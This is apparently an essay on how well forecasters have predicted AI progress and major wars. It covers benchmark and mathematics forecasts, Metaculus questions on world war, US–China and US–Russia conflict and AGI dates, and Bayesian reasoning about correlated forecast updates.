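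The forecast for AI-assisted work is harder to judge. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of working hours at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the panelists had been shown a starting estimate of 2%, which economists later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. Measured from that midpoint, AI-assisted work grew by about 40%, whereas the panelists had expected it to double. They may therefore have overestimated the growth, even though the percentage they forecast was too low.

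### The mathematics forecasts

The largest error, measured in years, was about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved another in September, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. Todd added that AI had by then also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

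LEAP's experts were closer, but they also expected a much longer wait. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

The 20% is about what you get if you assume that AI would only match the past pace of human mathematicians. One solution in 25 years is a 4% chance each year, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.96^5.5, or 20%, over the five and a half years to the end of 2030.

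The researchers' median of 2054 implies a 50% chance over 30 years. If the yearly chance, given that it hadn't happened yet, was constant, that is about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. The same calculation gives about 5% for LEAP's experts. Both groups would probably have given lower figures, since most people would expect the yearly chance to rise as AI improves. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, but this one came soon after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had also considered very unlikely.

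At least one low forecast was right. On Metaculus, 73 people answered *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), which had a deadline of July 2025. Their median forecast was 1%, and no AI had solved one by then.

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys can over-represent optimists. If the 2024 survey did, the profession as a whole was even further off about mathematics than the respondents were.

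### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

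This is an informal comparison of selected questions, not a score over a complete list, and it seems generous to some of the leaders. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk's December 2024 prediction that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. One of their panelists called the forecast that AI would write 90% of American code within six months a "fantastic dud". In a harsher self-assessment, Todd counted three formal forecasts inside the stated intervals and two that were much too slow.

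Todd's conclusion holds up best for benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. They deserve limited credit for this, because simply assuming no change would have produced the same forecast. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything about AI. People in the 2025 survey overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology, and forecasters in the older Metaculus tournament overestimated computing power and publications while underestimating benchmarks.

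### Why were the benchmark forecasts too low?

Todd's main explanation is that progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster pace would last. Todd's own early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. This explanation is plausible for forecasts from early 2025, but it can't explain the misses of 2022. By the end of 2025, forecasters had seen almost two years of the faster trend, yet LEAP's experts were still far too low on LiveCodeBench Pro that December. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's mid-January forecast for METR's time horizon already looked too conservative by early March. Part of the error must therefore have come from not expecting further acceleration.

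Todd also blames the shape of benchmark curves, which often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top (an S-curve). A rise from 2% to 4% can therefore represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and someone who extends the early scores in a straight line will predict later scores that are too low.

FrontierMath allows a rough test of how much the shape of the curve matters. In Epoch AI's own evaluations, the best score rose from about 18.7% for o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend nine months in a straight line gives 57%, and extending it along an S-curve, which is a straight line in log odds, gives 61%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, so the shape of the curve explains very little of this miss. It should matter more when scores start near zero, as they did on MATH. Assuming an S-curve can also make forecasts too high. Some respondents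 in the 2025 survey expected SWE-bench scores to rise sharply because the scores had reached the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast was seven points too high.

Sudden jumps in scores better explain several of the misses. One system took the MATH record from about 7% to 50%, and o3 took the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. A reader of Steinhardt's first review noted that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Nobody could have known when the MATH jump would come, so a low median for June 2022 was defensible, but forecasters were wrong to give a jump almost no probability. After a jump, forecasters also tend to expect another one too soon, as they did on FrontierMath in early 2025.

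In the 2022 tournament, some superforecaster teams also argued that progress would be slow because AI had disappointed many optimists over its roughly 75-year history. Others thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and not just larger models. These arguments may still be right about AGI, but they were a poor guide to the next three years of benchmark scores.

Todd adds that many people saw solving hard mathematics problems with known answers as quite different from having new ideas. That distinction turned out to matter less than they thought.

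### How many independent tests are there?

The four AI results in the 2022 tournament depended largely on the same improvements in language models, so counting each miss as separate evidence would overstate how wrong the forecasters were. If the results were independent, their joint probability would be the product of the four forecasts, which is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. If a single cause would have produced all four results or none, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest of the four forecasts, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

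The four results therefore favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of between 4 and 65, depending on how strongly the results are correlated. The lower end is much more believable, because two of the four came from tests of mathematics, and Epoch AI suggests that scores on even very different benchmarks may reflect the same underlying capability.

The earlier formula for correlated forecasters can also give a rough estimate of how many independent tests this record is equivalent to. Steinhardt's contest had four benchmarks, the 2022 tournament had four AI results, the 2025 survey had five benchmarks, and LEAP adds FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon. If the errors on these 16 questions have an average correlation of 0.3, the questions are equivalent to about three independent tests. If the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to about two.

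Grouping the forecasts by period gives a similar answer. They were clearly too low for 2022, for 2024 and 2025 in the tournament, and for 2026. They were mixed for 2023 and fairly close in the survey made just before 2025. If the medians had no bias, three clear misses would all be too low one time in eight, so their direction alone is not very convincing. Their size is stronger evidence, since several results were far outside what forecasters had considered likely.

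LEAP's forecasts for 2030 shouldn't count for much in such a tally yet, because so far events could only have shown them to be too low. Questions whose deadlines have passed are a fairer sample, and several of the forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high.

### Should aggregates be corrected for past errors?

Raising aggregate forecasts to correct for past underestimates can make them much less accurate. On MATH in 2022, the score rose about 3.9 times as far in log odds as forecasters had expected. The 2025 survey forecast that the FrontierMath score would rise from 24% to 40%. Multiplying that rise by 3.9 in log odds would have given a forecast of 85%. The actual score was 40.7%, so the correction would have increased the error from 0.7 to about 44 percentage points.

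The analyst might then have decided not to correct LEAP's FrontierMath forecast, just before AI reached the forecast level more than four years early. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so an analyst may correct for an error that they have already fixed, as Todd reports having done by the end of 2025.

Widening the forecasts upwards seems wiser than shifting them. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. If they had said 10%, their logarithmic score would have been 1.47 better when it happened, and only 0.08 worse if it hadn't. Raising such forecasts from 2.3% to 10% improves the average score as long as more than about 5% of these events occur. A longer upper tail would have helped in 2022 and 2026 and done little harm in 2025.

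A correction for benchmark forecasts can't simply be applied to AGI dates, because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, whose AGI timelines differ by decades mainly because they disagree about what benchmarks show. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

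## What do forecasts of major conflicts measure, and how have they done?

Forecasters of major wars, unlike forecasters of AGI, have past cases to count. But the count depends on which wars are considered "major", and that choice can change a forecast as much as the choice of threshold does for AGI.

### The "World War Three" question

About 3,300 people have answered Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and in September 2026 their aggregate was 22%. Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?* copies the criteria. The war has to meet two conditions:

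- the countries involved have at least 30% of world output, adjusted for price differences, or at least 50% of world population, in any year of the war;
- the war kills at least 10 million people, soldiers or civilians.

A country is involved if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths in combat, so one that only supplies weapons doesn't count.

The United States and China together produce about a third of world output, so a war between them would meet the first condition. A war between the United States and Russia would meet it only if several large allies joined. The second condition is much harder to meet. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has killed or wounded an estimated one million people, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. A war would have to cause more than ten times as many deaths to count as "World War Three".

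With a little over 23 years left, a 22% probability implies a constant risk of about 1.1% a year. The forecast on the same question was 10–15% before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and 20–25% afterwards. It had reached 31% by December 2024, and Metaculus showed 25% in June 2026. If the yearly risk had stayed constant, the shrinking period would have lowered the forecast only from 31% to 29% by September 2026, so it explains little of the fall since 2024.

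Forecasters who agree on the risk may be thinking of different wars. On shibboleth's question *If there is a WW3, what longitude will it start in?*, 47 forecasters gave a median of 88.6° east, roughly the longitude of Kolkata. The middle half of the probability ran from 37.7°, about the longitude of Donetsk in eastern Ukraine, to 122.8°, just east of Taiwan. The median probably fell where it did because some forecasters were worried about Russia and others about China, not because they expected a world war to start near Kolkata.

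Manifold's own market on the date of a world war has only four traders. It gives a 60% chance of one before 2036 and a 50% chance before 2050, which can't both be right, since any war before 2036 is also before 2050. Most of its other prices are exactly 50%, probably because nobody has traded on them.

### War with Russia and war with China

Metaculus' *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021) requires far fewer deaths. American and Russian forces must together suffer at least 1,000 battle-related deaths from fighting each other within one calendar year. Battles between Russia and an American ally, such as Poland, don't count.

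The aggregate was 10% in October 2025. Another 94 people forecast when such a war would start if it happened, and their median was November 2031. Together, the two forecasts imply about a 5% chance in the first six years and another 5% in the following 18, so the annual risk falls from about 0.8% to 0.3%. Forecasters also gave a 15% chance of direct conflict between Russia and a NATO member before 2027, which shows how much excluding allies matters.

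TomL's Metaculus question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) stood at 22% in December 2021, according to Beck's essay for a Metaculus contest. Metaculus showed 9% in December 2024 and 15% in November 2025.

| Question | Date of reading | Aggregate | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | December 2021 | 22% | 1.9% |
| US–China war before 2035 | December 2024 | 9% | 0.9% |
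| US–China war before 2035 | November 2025 | 15% | 1.8% |
| US–China war before 2050 | November 2025 | 15% | 0.7% |
| Active US–China warfare before 2027 | November 2025 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | October 2025 | 10% | 0.4% |

The forecast for 2035 was seven percentage points lower in November 2025 than in December 2021, but the implied risk per year was almost the same because the later forecast covered about four fewer years.

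The November 2025 forecasts for 2035 and 2050 were both 15%, and they can both be right only if there is no risk from 2035 to 2049. If the annual risk implied by the 2035 forecast stayed constant, the chance before 2050 would be about 35%. The 2050 forecast is more likely to be out of date, because that question had only 60 forecasters, while the 2035 question had 575.

These forecasts are also somewhat inconsistent with the "World War Three" forecast. Taken at face value, the chances of a US–China war and a US–Russia war before 2050 add up to no more than 25%, and many such wars would kill far fewer than 10 million people. Yet the chance of a world war was 25% in June 2026 and 22% in September. A world war could start in other ways, but they would have to be very likely to explain the difference. Either the forecasts for the two wars are too low or the one for a world war is too high.

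Some other forecasts are more consistent with each other. On Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond with military force?* (2022), 1,260 forecasters gave a 65% chance that it would. If every US–China war began this way and every American response led to war, a 15% chance of war would imply a 23% chance of invasion. Metaculus forecasters have put the chance of a full-scale invasion within ten years at a similar 25%.

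Lowering the threshold to 100 deaths raises the forecast a lot. Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China* (2021), which uses that threshold and runs until 2050, has an aggregate of 49%, more than three times the forecast for a war over the same period. The corresponding figure for China and Taiwan is 70%, with a 75% chance that allies would then give Taiwan direct military support. Multiplying the two gives a 53% chance of a conflict in which allies support Taiwan directly, which is close to the 49%, although those allies might not include the United States.

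The nuclear forecasts are harder to reconcile with the rest. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be nuclear conflict between any of the US, China, and Taiwan* put the chance at 4% by 2035. By November it had fallen to 1.5%, while the forecast for a US–China war had risen from 9% to 15%. If nuclear conflict could come only through such a war, these forecasts imply that the chance of the war turning nuclear fell from 44% to 10% in less than a year. No event in 2025 seems large enough to justify that. The nuclear question had only 28 forecasters in November, so a few new or revised forecasts could have moved it.

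### The "Great Power" war of April 2024

Metaculus resolved question 4441, Barnett's *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (2020), with a date of 21 April 2024, which means it counts the next great-power war as having already happened. The median forecast from the question's 153 forecasters was July 2035.

No new war began that week, but on 22 April the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published its list of the largest military spenders in 2023. SIPRI's *Global military spending surges amid war, rising tensions and insecurity* (2024) put Russia in the top three and Ukraine eighth, up from eleventh a year earlier, after Ukraine's spending rose by 51% to $64.8 billion. If the question treated the ten largest spenders as great powers, the war between Russia and Ukraine, already in its third year, became a great-power war under the new ranking.

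The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial but fairly strong. The recorded time, 16:00 UTC on 21 April, is midnight at the start of 22 April in time zones such as Singapore's, so whoever entered it may have meant 22 April, the day of SIPRI's announcement. Metaculus annulled ForkLeaf's companion question, *Will the next "Great Power" war be a nuclear war?*, whose subject tags include SIPRI, Japan and India. A replacement for question 4441 now defines great powers by GDP, population or permanent membership of the UN Security Council, which would be a sensible change if military spending had caused the problem.

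A database of forecasts would record the median as more than 11 years too late. But most people who chose a date in the 2030s were probably thinking of a war such as one between the United States and China, and nothing that happened in April 2024 shows they were wrong about that. Because the rule was based on spending, they needed to forecast Ukraine's defence budget. Anyone who had read the rule closely in 2023 could have seen that Ukraine, which was already at war with Russia, was one place short of the top ten.

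An analyst who used question 4441 to correct other conflict forecasts would move their predicted dates earlier because of a change in a spending table. The replacement question had a median of March 2042 in October 2024 and April 2045 in a later reading, when it had 19 forecasters. Its median is later than the old question's partly because it asks about a different set of countries.

### How often have great powers fought?

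80,000 Hours counts about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years. If the risk had always been the same, it would be 2% a year, and the chance of no such war between 1945 and 2022 would be

0.98^77 = 21%

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, calls this the constant-risk view. The alternative is that the peace since 1945 reflects a lasting fall in the risk. A 21% chance makes the long peace somewhat surprising, but is far too high to rule out luck.

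Even the count of zero wars between great powers since 1945 depends on whether China was already a great power when its soldiers fought Americans in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. If it was, there has been one such war, compared with about 1.5 expected at a constant risk of 2% a year. The chance of one or none at that risk is 54%, so the record would not be surprising.

People who think war has become rarer point to nuclear weapons, which make a great-power war far more destructive, and to the growth of trade, with the value of world exports rising almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. They also cite international institutions and the spread of democracy, because democracies have almost never fought each other. But democracy can't explain the Cold War peace, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and it is little reason for reassurance about China or Russia today.

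The political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined uses of force between countries since 1800 and found no clear long-term decline, and no strong trend in how deadly wars were. By the first measure, the Cold War was more violent on average than any other period except the world wars. But great-power wars are such a small share of all wars that a fall in their frequency might not show up in his data. Vision of Humanity's *New methodology ranks military might* reports 59 conflicts in the 2024 Global Peace Index, the most since the Second World War. This count has a similar limitation, because there can be many small wars even when the risk of a very large one is low.

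Clare combined the two views. He started with a 65% probability that the risk had stayed constant and 35% that it had fallen. The 77 years of peace are more likely if the risk fell, so updating on them reversed the probabilities to 35% and 65%. This gives about a 45% chance of a great-power war before 2100. Starting with 80% on constant risk raises the chance of war to 55%, and starting with 40% lowers it to 35%.

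For the years before 2050, the same mixture gives about 20%. In the later profile, 80,000 Hours puts the chance at about one in three, close to the 38% implied by a constant 2% chance each year. Current tensions account for some of the increase. 80,000 Hours also draws on published forecasts, so its estimate is not a fully independent check on them.

These estimates make Metaculus's 22% for a world war look high. According to the profile, the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. If so, the chance of one that kills 10 million people must be less than half the one-in-three chance of a great-power war, or under 17%. Clare earlier put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at about 10% by 2100, although that threshold is considerably higher than 10 million deaths.

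Counting by great-power transitions, in which the balance between leading states shifts, gives a much higher figure. Three-quarters of the transitions since 1500 have involved a highly destructive war between great powers, according to NDU Press (2024). Inferring a 75% chance of war from China's rise could be misleading, because there have been few transitions, historians identified them afterwards, and most took place before nuclear weapons existed. The figure also doesn't specify a time period, so it can't be converted into a yearly probability of war.

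### Nuclear forecasts after the invasion of Ukraine

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus asked 13 experienced forecasters, most with scores in the top 2% on the site, about the risk that the war would turn nuclear. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives their median forecasts as of 24 March for events before the end of the year.

| Event before 2023 | Median forecast |
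|---|---|
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 35% |
| Russia detonates a nuclear weapon, including in a test | 11% |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia | 2% |
| Someone detonates a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 1% or less |
| The US and Russia each launch at least 100 warheads at the other side | 0.35% |

The forecasters thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely path to a full-scale exchange. They counted two serious incidents in the previous 50 years, in 1983 and 1995, which gives a 4% chance of another in any year. They then had to judge how likely such an incident was to lead to war during a crisis. Their estimate of 0.35% for the rest of 2022 is similar to the figure they cite for the Cold War, about 0.4% a year.

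None of the five events happened before 2023. Russia announced the first delivery of nuclear weapons to Belarus in June 2023, after the deadline, but the forecasters were right to take that possibility seriously.

The absence of a nuclear attack is very weak evidence about whether 2% or 1% was the right forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives nuclear use a 1% chance in a year and another gives it 10%. If the year passes without nuclear use, an observer who began by trusting them equally should raise their confidence in the first only from 50% to about 52%, because the two forecasters gave that outcome similar probabilities, 99% and 90%. Distinguishing 1% from 0.1% this way is even harder.

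Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there would have been about a 44% chance of this even if the risk had been 1% every year. It would take about 300 years without nuclear use to reject a constant risk of 1% a year at the usual 5% significance level, and 29 years to reject 10%.

The absence of a conflict is stronger evidence against very high forecasts than against low ones. Bob Woodward's 2024 book *War* reports that the US government at one point in 2022 put the risk of Russian nuclear use at 50%. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which was about twice as likely if the true risk was 2% as if it was 50%. That only modestly favours the lower estimate, and the two estimates come from different months of the war.

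Except on the question about a full-scale exchange, forecasters could not enter a probability below 1%, though many wanted to. The figure for Ukraine could therefore mean 1% or 0.1%. Metaculus also had little relevant experience, since only three of its settled questions were then about nuclear threats and 20 about armed conflict.

A single rare event can also change which forecasters appear more accurate. In the 25-year study of nuclear proliferation and borders, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists would have lost their advantage over other forecasters if a nuclear war had occurred before 2022.

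### Clashes with China and the war on Iran

Forecasts of smaller conflicts can be checked sooner. In December 2021, Beck reported Metaculus forecasts of deadly clashes before 2024 between China and three other countries: 39% for India, 21% for Taiwan and 8% for the United States. None of these clashes happened. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.068, where lower is better, but someone who always predicted peace would have scored zero. Three related questions are too few to tell whether the forecasters overestimated the risk.

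Beck noticed that these probabilities could not describe a constant risk, because a 39% chance of a clash with India every two years would give more than a 90% chance over ten. The forecasters seem to have expected a tense period that would pass. Their forecasts for full-scale war by 2035 differed by only six points between India and the United States, compared with 31 points for a clash. Border fighting between China and India is more likely than a clash between China and the United States, but less likely to grow into a war.

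In October 2025, Manifold's *What will the next major global conflict be?* gave "USA vs Iran" a 1.7% chance and "Israel vs Iran" 2%. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The low probabilities are less of a miss than they look, because the market was about which war would come *first*, under a loose definition that any two countries could meet with sustained fighting and significant casualties. "Other" stood at 76%. A trader who was sure that the United States would attack Iran in 2026 could still have given that option a low probability because some other war was likely to qualify sooner. The market also had only 13 traders and used play money, so its probabilities are weak evidence of what informed people expected.

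A conflict question can remain uncertain after fighting has started. During the Iran war, another market, on Manifold, put the probability of a new major war in 2026 at 69%. A trader commented that 6,000 to 9,000 people had died in the Iran war and that a war usually needs more than 10,000 deaths in a year to count as major. The market depended on how Wikipedia would classify the war, so traders had to forecast its editors' decisions as well as the fighting. New major wars had occurred in eight of the previous 12 years, which by itself suggests a probability of 67%.

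### Surveys of foreign-policy experts

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveys strategists about the next ten years. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* quotes its finding, published in February 2025, that 40% of respondents expected a world war within a decade. The Metaculus forecast from two months earlier was 31% before 2050, which implies about 14% over ten years.

Part of the difference is that the 40% is a share of people, not a probability. If "expect" means a chance above 50%, the respondents' average probability could be as low as about 20%, if 40% of them put the chance just above 50% and the rest put it at zero. It could also be as high as 70%. Respondents may also have had a smaller war in mind, since a conflict could reasonably be called a world war long before it had killed 10 million people. Nearly 450 experts answered the next survey, in November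 and December 2025. One of the futures they pointed to, according to Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, is a conflict over Taiwan that threatens to become a world war.

The Council on Foreign Relations instead asks its experts to assess thirty existing or possible conflicts by how likely each is to start or escalate in the next year and how much it would affect American interests, according to its *Preventive Priorities Survey Launch*. The survey gives no numerical probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or test calibration. Researchers can still check whether the conflicts judged more likely to start or escalate did so more often, and thirty conflicts a year would build a record much faster than one question about 2050.

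Some surveys do ask experts for probabilities. In a 2015 poll that Tse describes, 50 international relations experts gave a median probability of 5% that, within 20 years, a nuclear war between great powers would kill 80 million people. That is about 0.26% a year, roughly a quarter of the annual probability that Metaculus's world-war forecast implies. However, the poll asked about a war that had to be nuclear and kill eight times as many people as in the Metaculus question.

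The Forecasting Research Institute uses an even higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people. A war that killed ten times as many people as Metaculus requires would not meet it. In the institute's 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would kill that many people within a five-year period by 2050, and 13 nuclear experts gave a median of 3.4%. In Wave 9 of LEAP, it asked about deaths on that scale from any cause, so a pandemic would count as well as a war.

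## Do the aggregates show that transformative AI or a major war is near?

Some decisions depend on whether an unusually important period is close. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, defines the "hinge" as the time when using money or effort directly, instead of saving it, can do the most good. MacAskill doubts that this time is now, partly because being alive at the most influential of so many possible times would be a remarkable coincidence. Good evidence that transformative AI was a few years away would be a strong reason to disagree with him.

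The question matters to patient philanthropists, who invest money now to give away more later. At 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows 3.4-fold in 25 years. But if AI transforms society in 2030, donors who are still saving will have missed their chance to influence how that happens. Governments would also like an early warning, because some of their preparations take years. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities appear in the late 2020s, and propose tracking many indicators in real time, more like quantitative traders.

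### Two Metaculus medians

Metaculus medians are the most obvious place to look for such a warning, because forecasters update them continuously. In 2020 the median for general AI was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The median for weakly general AI also moved earlier. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported it as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecast in early 2020.

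Since then the medians have moved in both directions. In December 2024, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 11 December 2026. It was 2 May 2027 in July 2025 and 17 October 2027 by October 2025, according to the question's page, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). For general AI, the Metaculus median moved from 1 January 2032 in about December 2024 to 4 April 2030 in early 2025. The table adds Metaculus readings from June 2026 and from a later page that dates from between July and October.

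| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Years ahead | General AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 | January 2032 | 7 |
| Early 2025 | – | – | April 2030 | 5 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 | – | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 | 6.7 |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | About 1 | November 2030 | About 4 |

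For a year and a half, the median forecast for weakly general AI stayed about two years away, although AI improved a great deal. The resolution criteria may explain this, because few companies have a commercial reason to try the required Turing test and video game on one system. If one system could already do both, and there were a 29% chance each year that someone would demonstrate it, the median would stay about two years away until the demonstration, however capable AI became.

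The question about general AI has a similar problem, because its criteria require robotics but no long projects. The median date could therefore still be in the 2030s after AI had transformed office work, or it could come before AI had changed much.

The newest readings are the first in the table to put weakly general AI much less than two years away. Within a few months, the median date for general AI also moved earlier by more than two years.

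### What movement means

A rational probability for a fixed date should not drift predictably. If forecasters expect to give general AI a 60% chance by 2031 when they answer next month, they already have reason to give it 60% today. Their current probability p should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Here q is the chance that alarming news arrives, p₁ is what they would believe after it, and p₀ is what they would believe without it.

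The probability should still usually change as time passes. With a yearly hazard of 1.1%, a 22% chance of a world war before 2050 falls to about 21% after a year of peace. But there is also a 1.1% chance that a war starts during the year and the probability jumps to 100%, so the weighted average of the two outcomes is still 22%.

A median date, by contrast, should move later as time passes without the event. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. If we draw straight lines between these points, about 40% of the probability fell before mid-June 2026. Half of the remaining 60% fell before early 2029, so the median should have moved to early 2029 if forecasters had learned nothing except that the event hadn't happened. The actual median in mid-June 2026 was June 2028. This was 18 months later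 than the original median, but early enough to show that forecasters had come to expect weakly general AI sooner than their 2024 forecast implied.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for general AI in 2025. By October, the passage of time alone should have moved the median from the early 2025 forecast to about the beginning of 2032. It moved to June 2033, so forecasters did lengthen their timelines that year.

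Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin provide a more general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%:

M = Σ (p_{t+1} − p_t)²

R = p_first × (1 − p_first) − p_last × (1 − p_last)

For a rational forecaster, M and R are equal on average. News that moves a probability should also, on average, bring the forecaster closer to knowing the answer. If M is consistently larger than R, the forecaster is overreacting to news or responding to noise.

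To apply this to Metaculus, we can convert each reading into the chance that general AI arrives by the end of 2030. The results are roughly 44%, 52%, 37%, 36% and 51%. The total movement is 0.05, about a fifth of what we would expect over the question's whole life, but the uncertainty has not fallen, because the forecast began and ended near 50%.

One question can't prove that the forecasters overreacted, since M and R are equal only on average. Some of the movement may also have come from different people answering, because Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily. Still, the amount of movement is a reason not to read too much into the latest drop. In early 2025 the median date also became more than a year and a half earlier within a few months, and by October it had shifted later again by more than three years.

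The much larger fall since 2020 is harder to dismiss as noise. Forecasters may still have been rational, since the success of language models was a big surprise that affected every forecast at once. According to Alexander, some experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as a single correlated failure and expect future forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that forecasters' usual method of starting from a base rate works badly for AI. If they are right, timelines may still be too long.

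### Many forecasters and one piece of news

When many forecasters shorten their timelines at once, it is tempting to treat each of them as a separate witness. Bayes' rule shows how misleading this can be. In terms of odds, it says

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is not near.

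Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A research group is about to publish a report that has a 60% chance of being alarming if AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 30% chance if it won't, so an alarming report has a likelihood ratio of 2. The reader won't see the report, but will see whether forecasters move their dates earlier. Each forecaster has a 90% chance of doing so if the report is alarming and a 30% chance if it isn't.

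If one forecaster moves, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 1.4. The table shows what the reader should believe after several forecasters move, both if they all read the same report and if each read a different, independent one.

| Forecasters who moved earlier | Independent reports | Same report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 39% | 32% |
| 10 | 86% | 33% |

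If the forecasters all rely on the same report, even a thousand of them can't raise the probability above 33%, because they can only convince the reader that the report was alarming. A reader who has already seen the report should put the probability at 33% before any of them respond, and learns nothing from their forecasts unless they understand the report better than the reader does.

Something close to this happened in November 2026, when METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers reached this conclusion after 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could have helped competitors.

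Several prominent people then gave very short timelines. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some of the evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones adds that most people in this community still thought such extreme risks were a few years away.

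These statements are not independent of the METR report or of one another, so a reader who already knew of the report should react to them much less than their number suggests. Because of the redactions, most readers can't check the report and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR gave a wide range, saying it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But Cotra and a few others may have seen more than the public, so their views deserve some extra weight.

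thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, complained that many people should have made these updates months earlier, and asked what they had expected METR to find. The formula for p makes this objection more precise. Suppose a forecaster would give superhuman AI by the end of 2027 a 60% chance after an alarming report and 20% otherwise. If the forecaster thought such a report had a 70% chance of appearing, the right probability beforehand was 48%, and the report should have changed it by only 12 points. If the chance was 4%, the right probability was about 22%, and a jump to 60% was reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of the kind of acceleration that occurred at about 4%, so a big update was consistent with his earlier views.

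The Metaculus readings show that forecasters had begun to shorten their timelines before November. The readings predate the METR report, so they can't be a response to it.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project explains its forecast dates, so its revisions are easier to assess than a crowd's. It published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

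The project then moved its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

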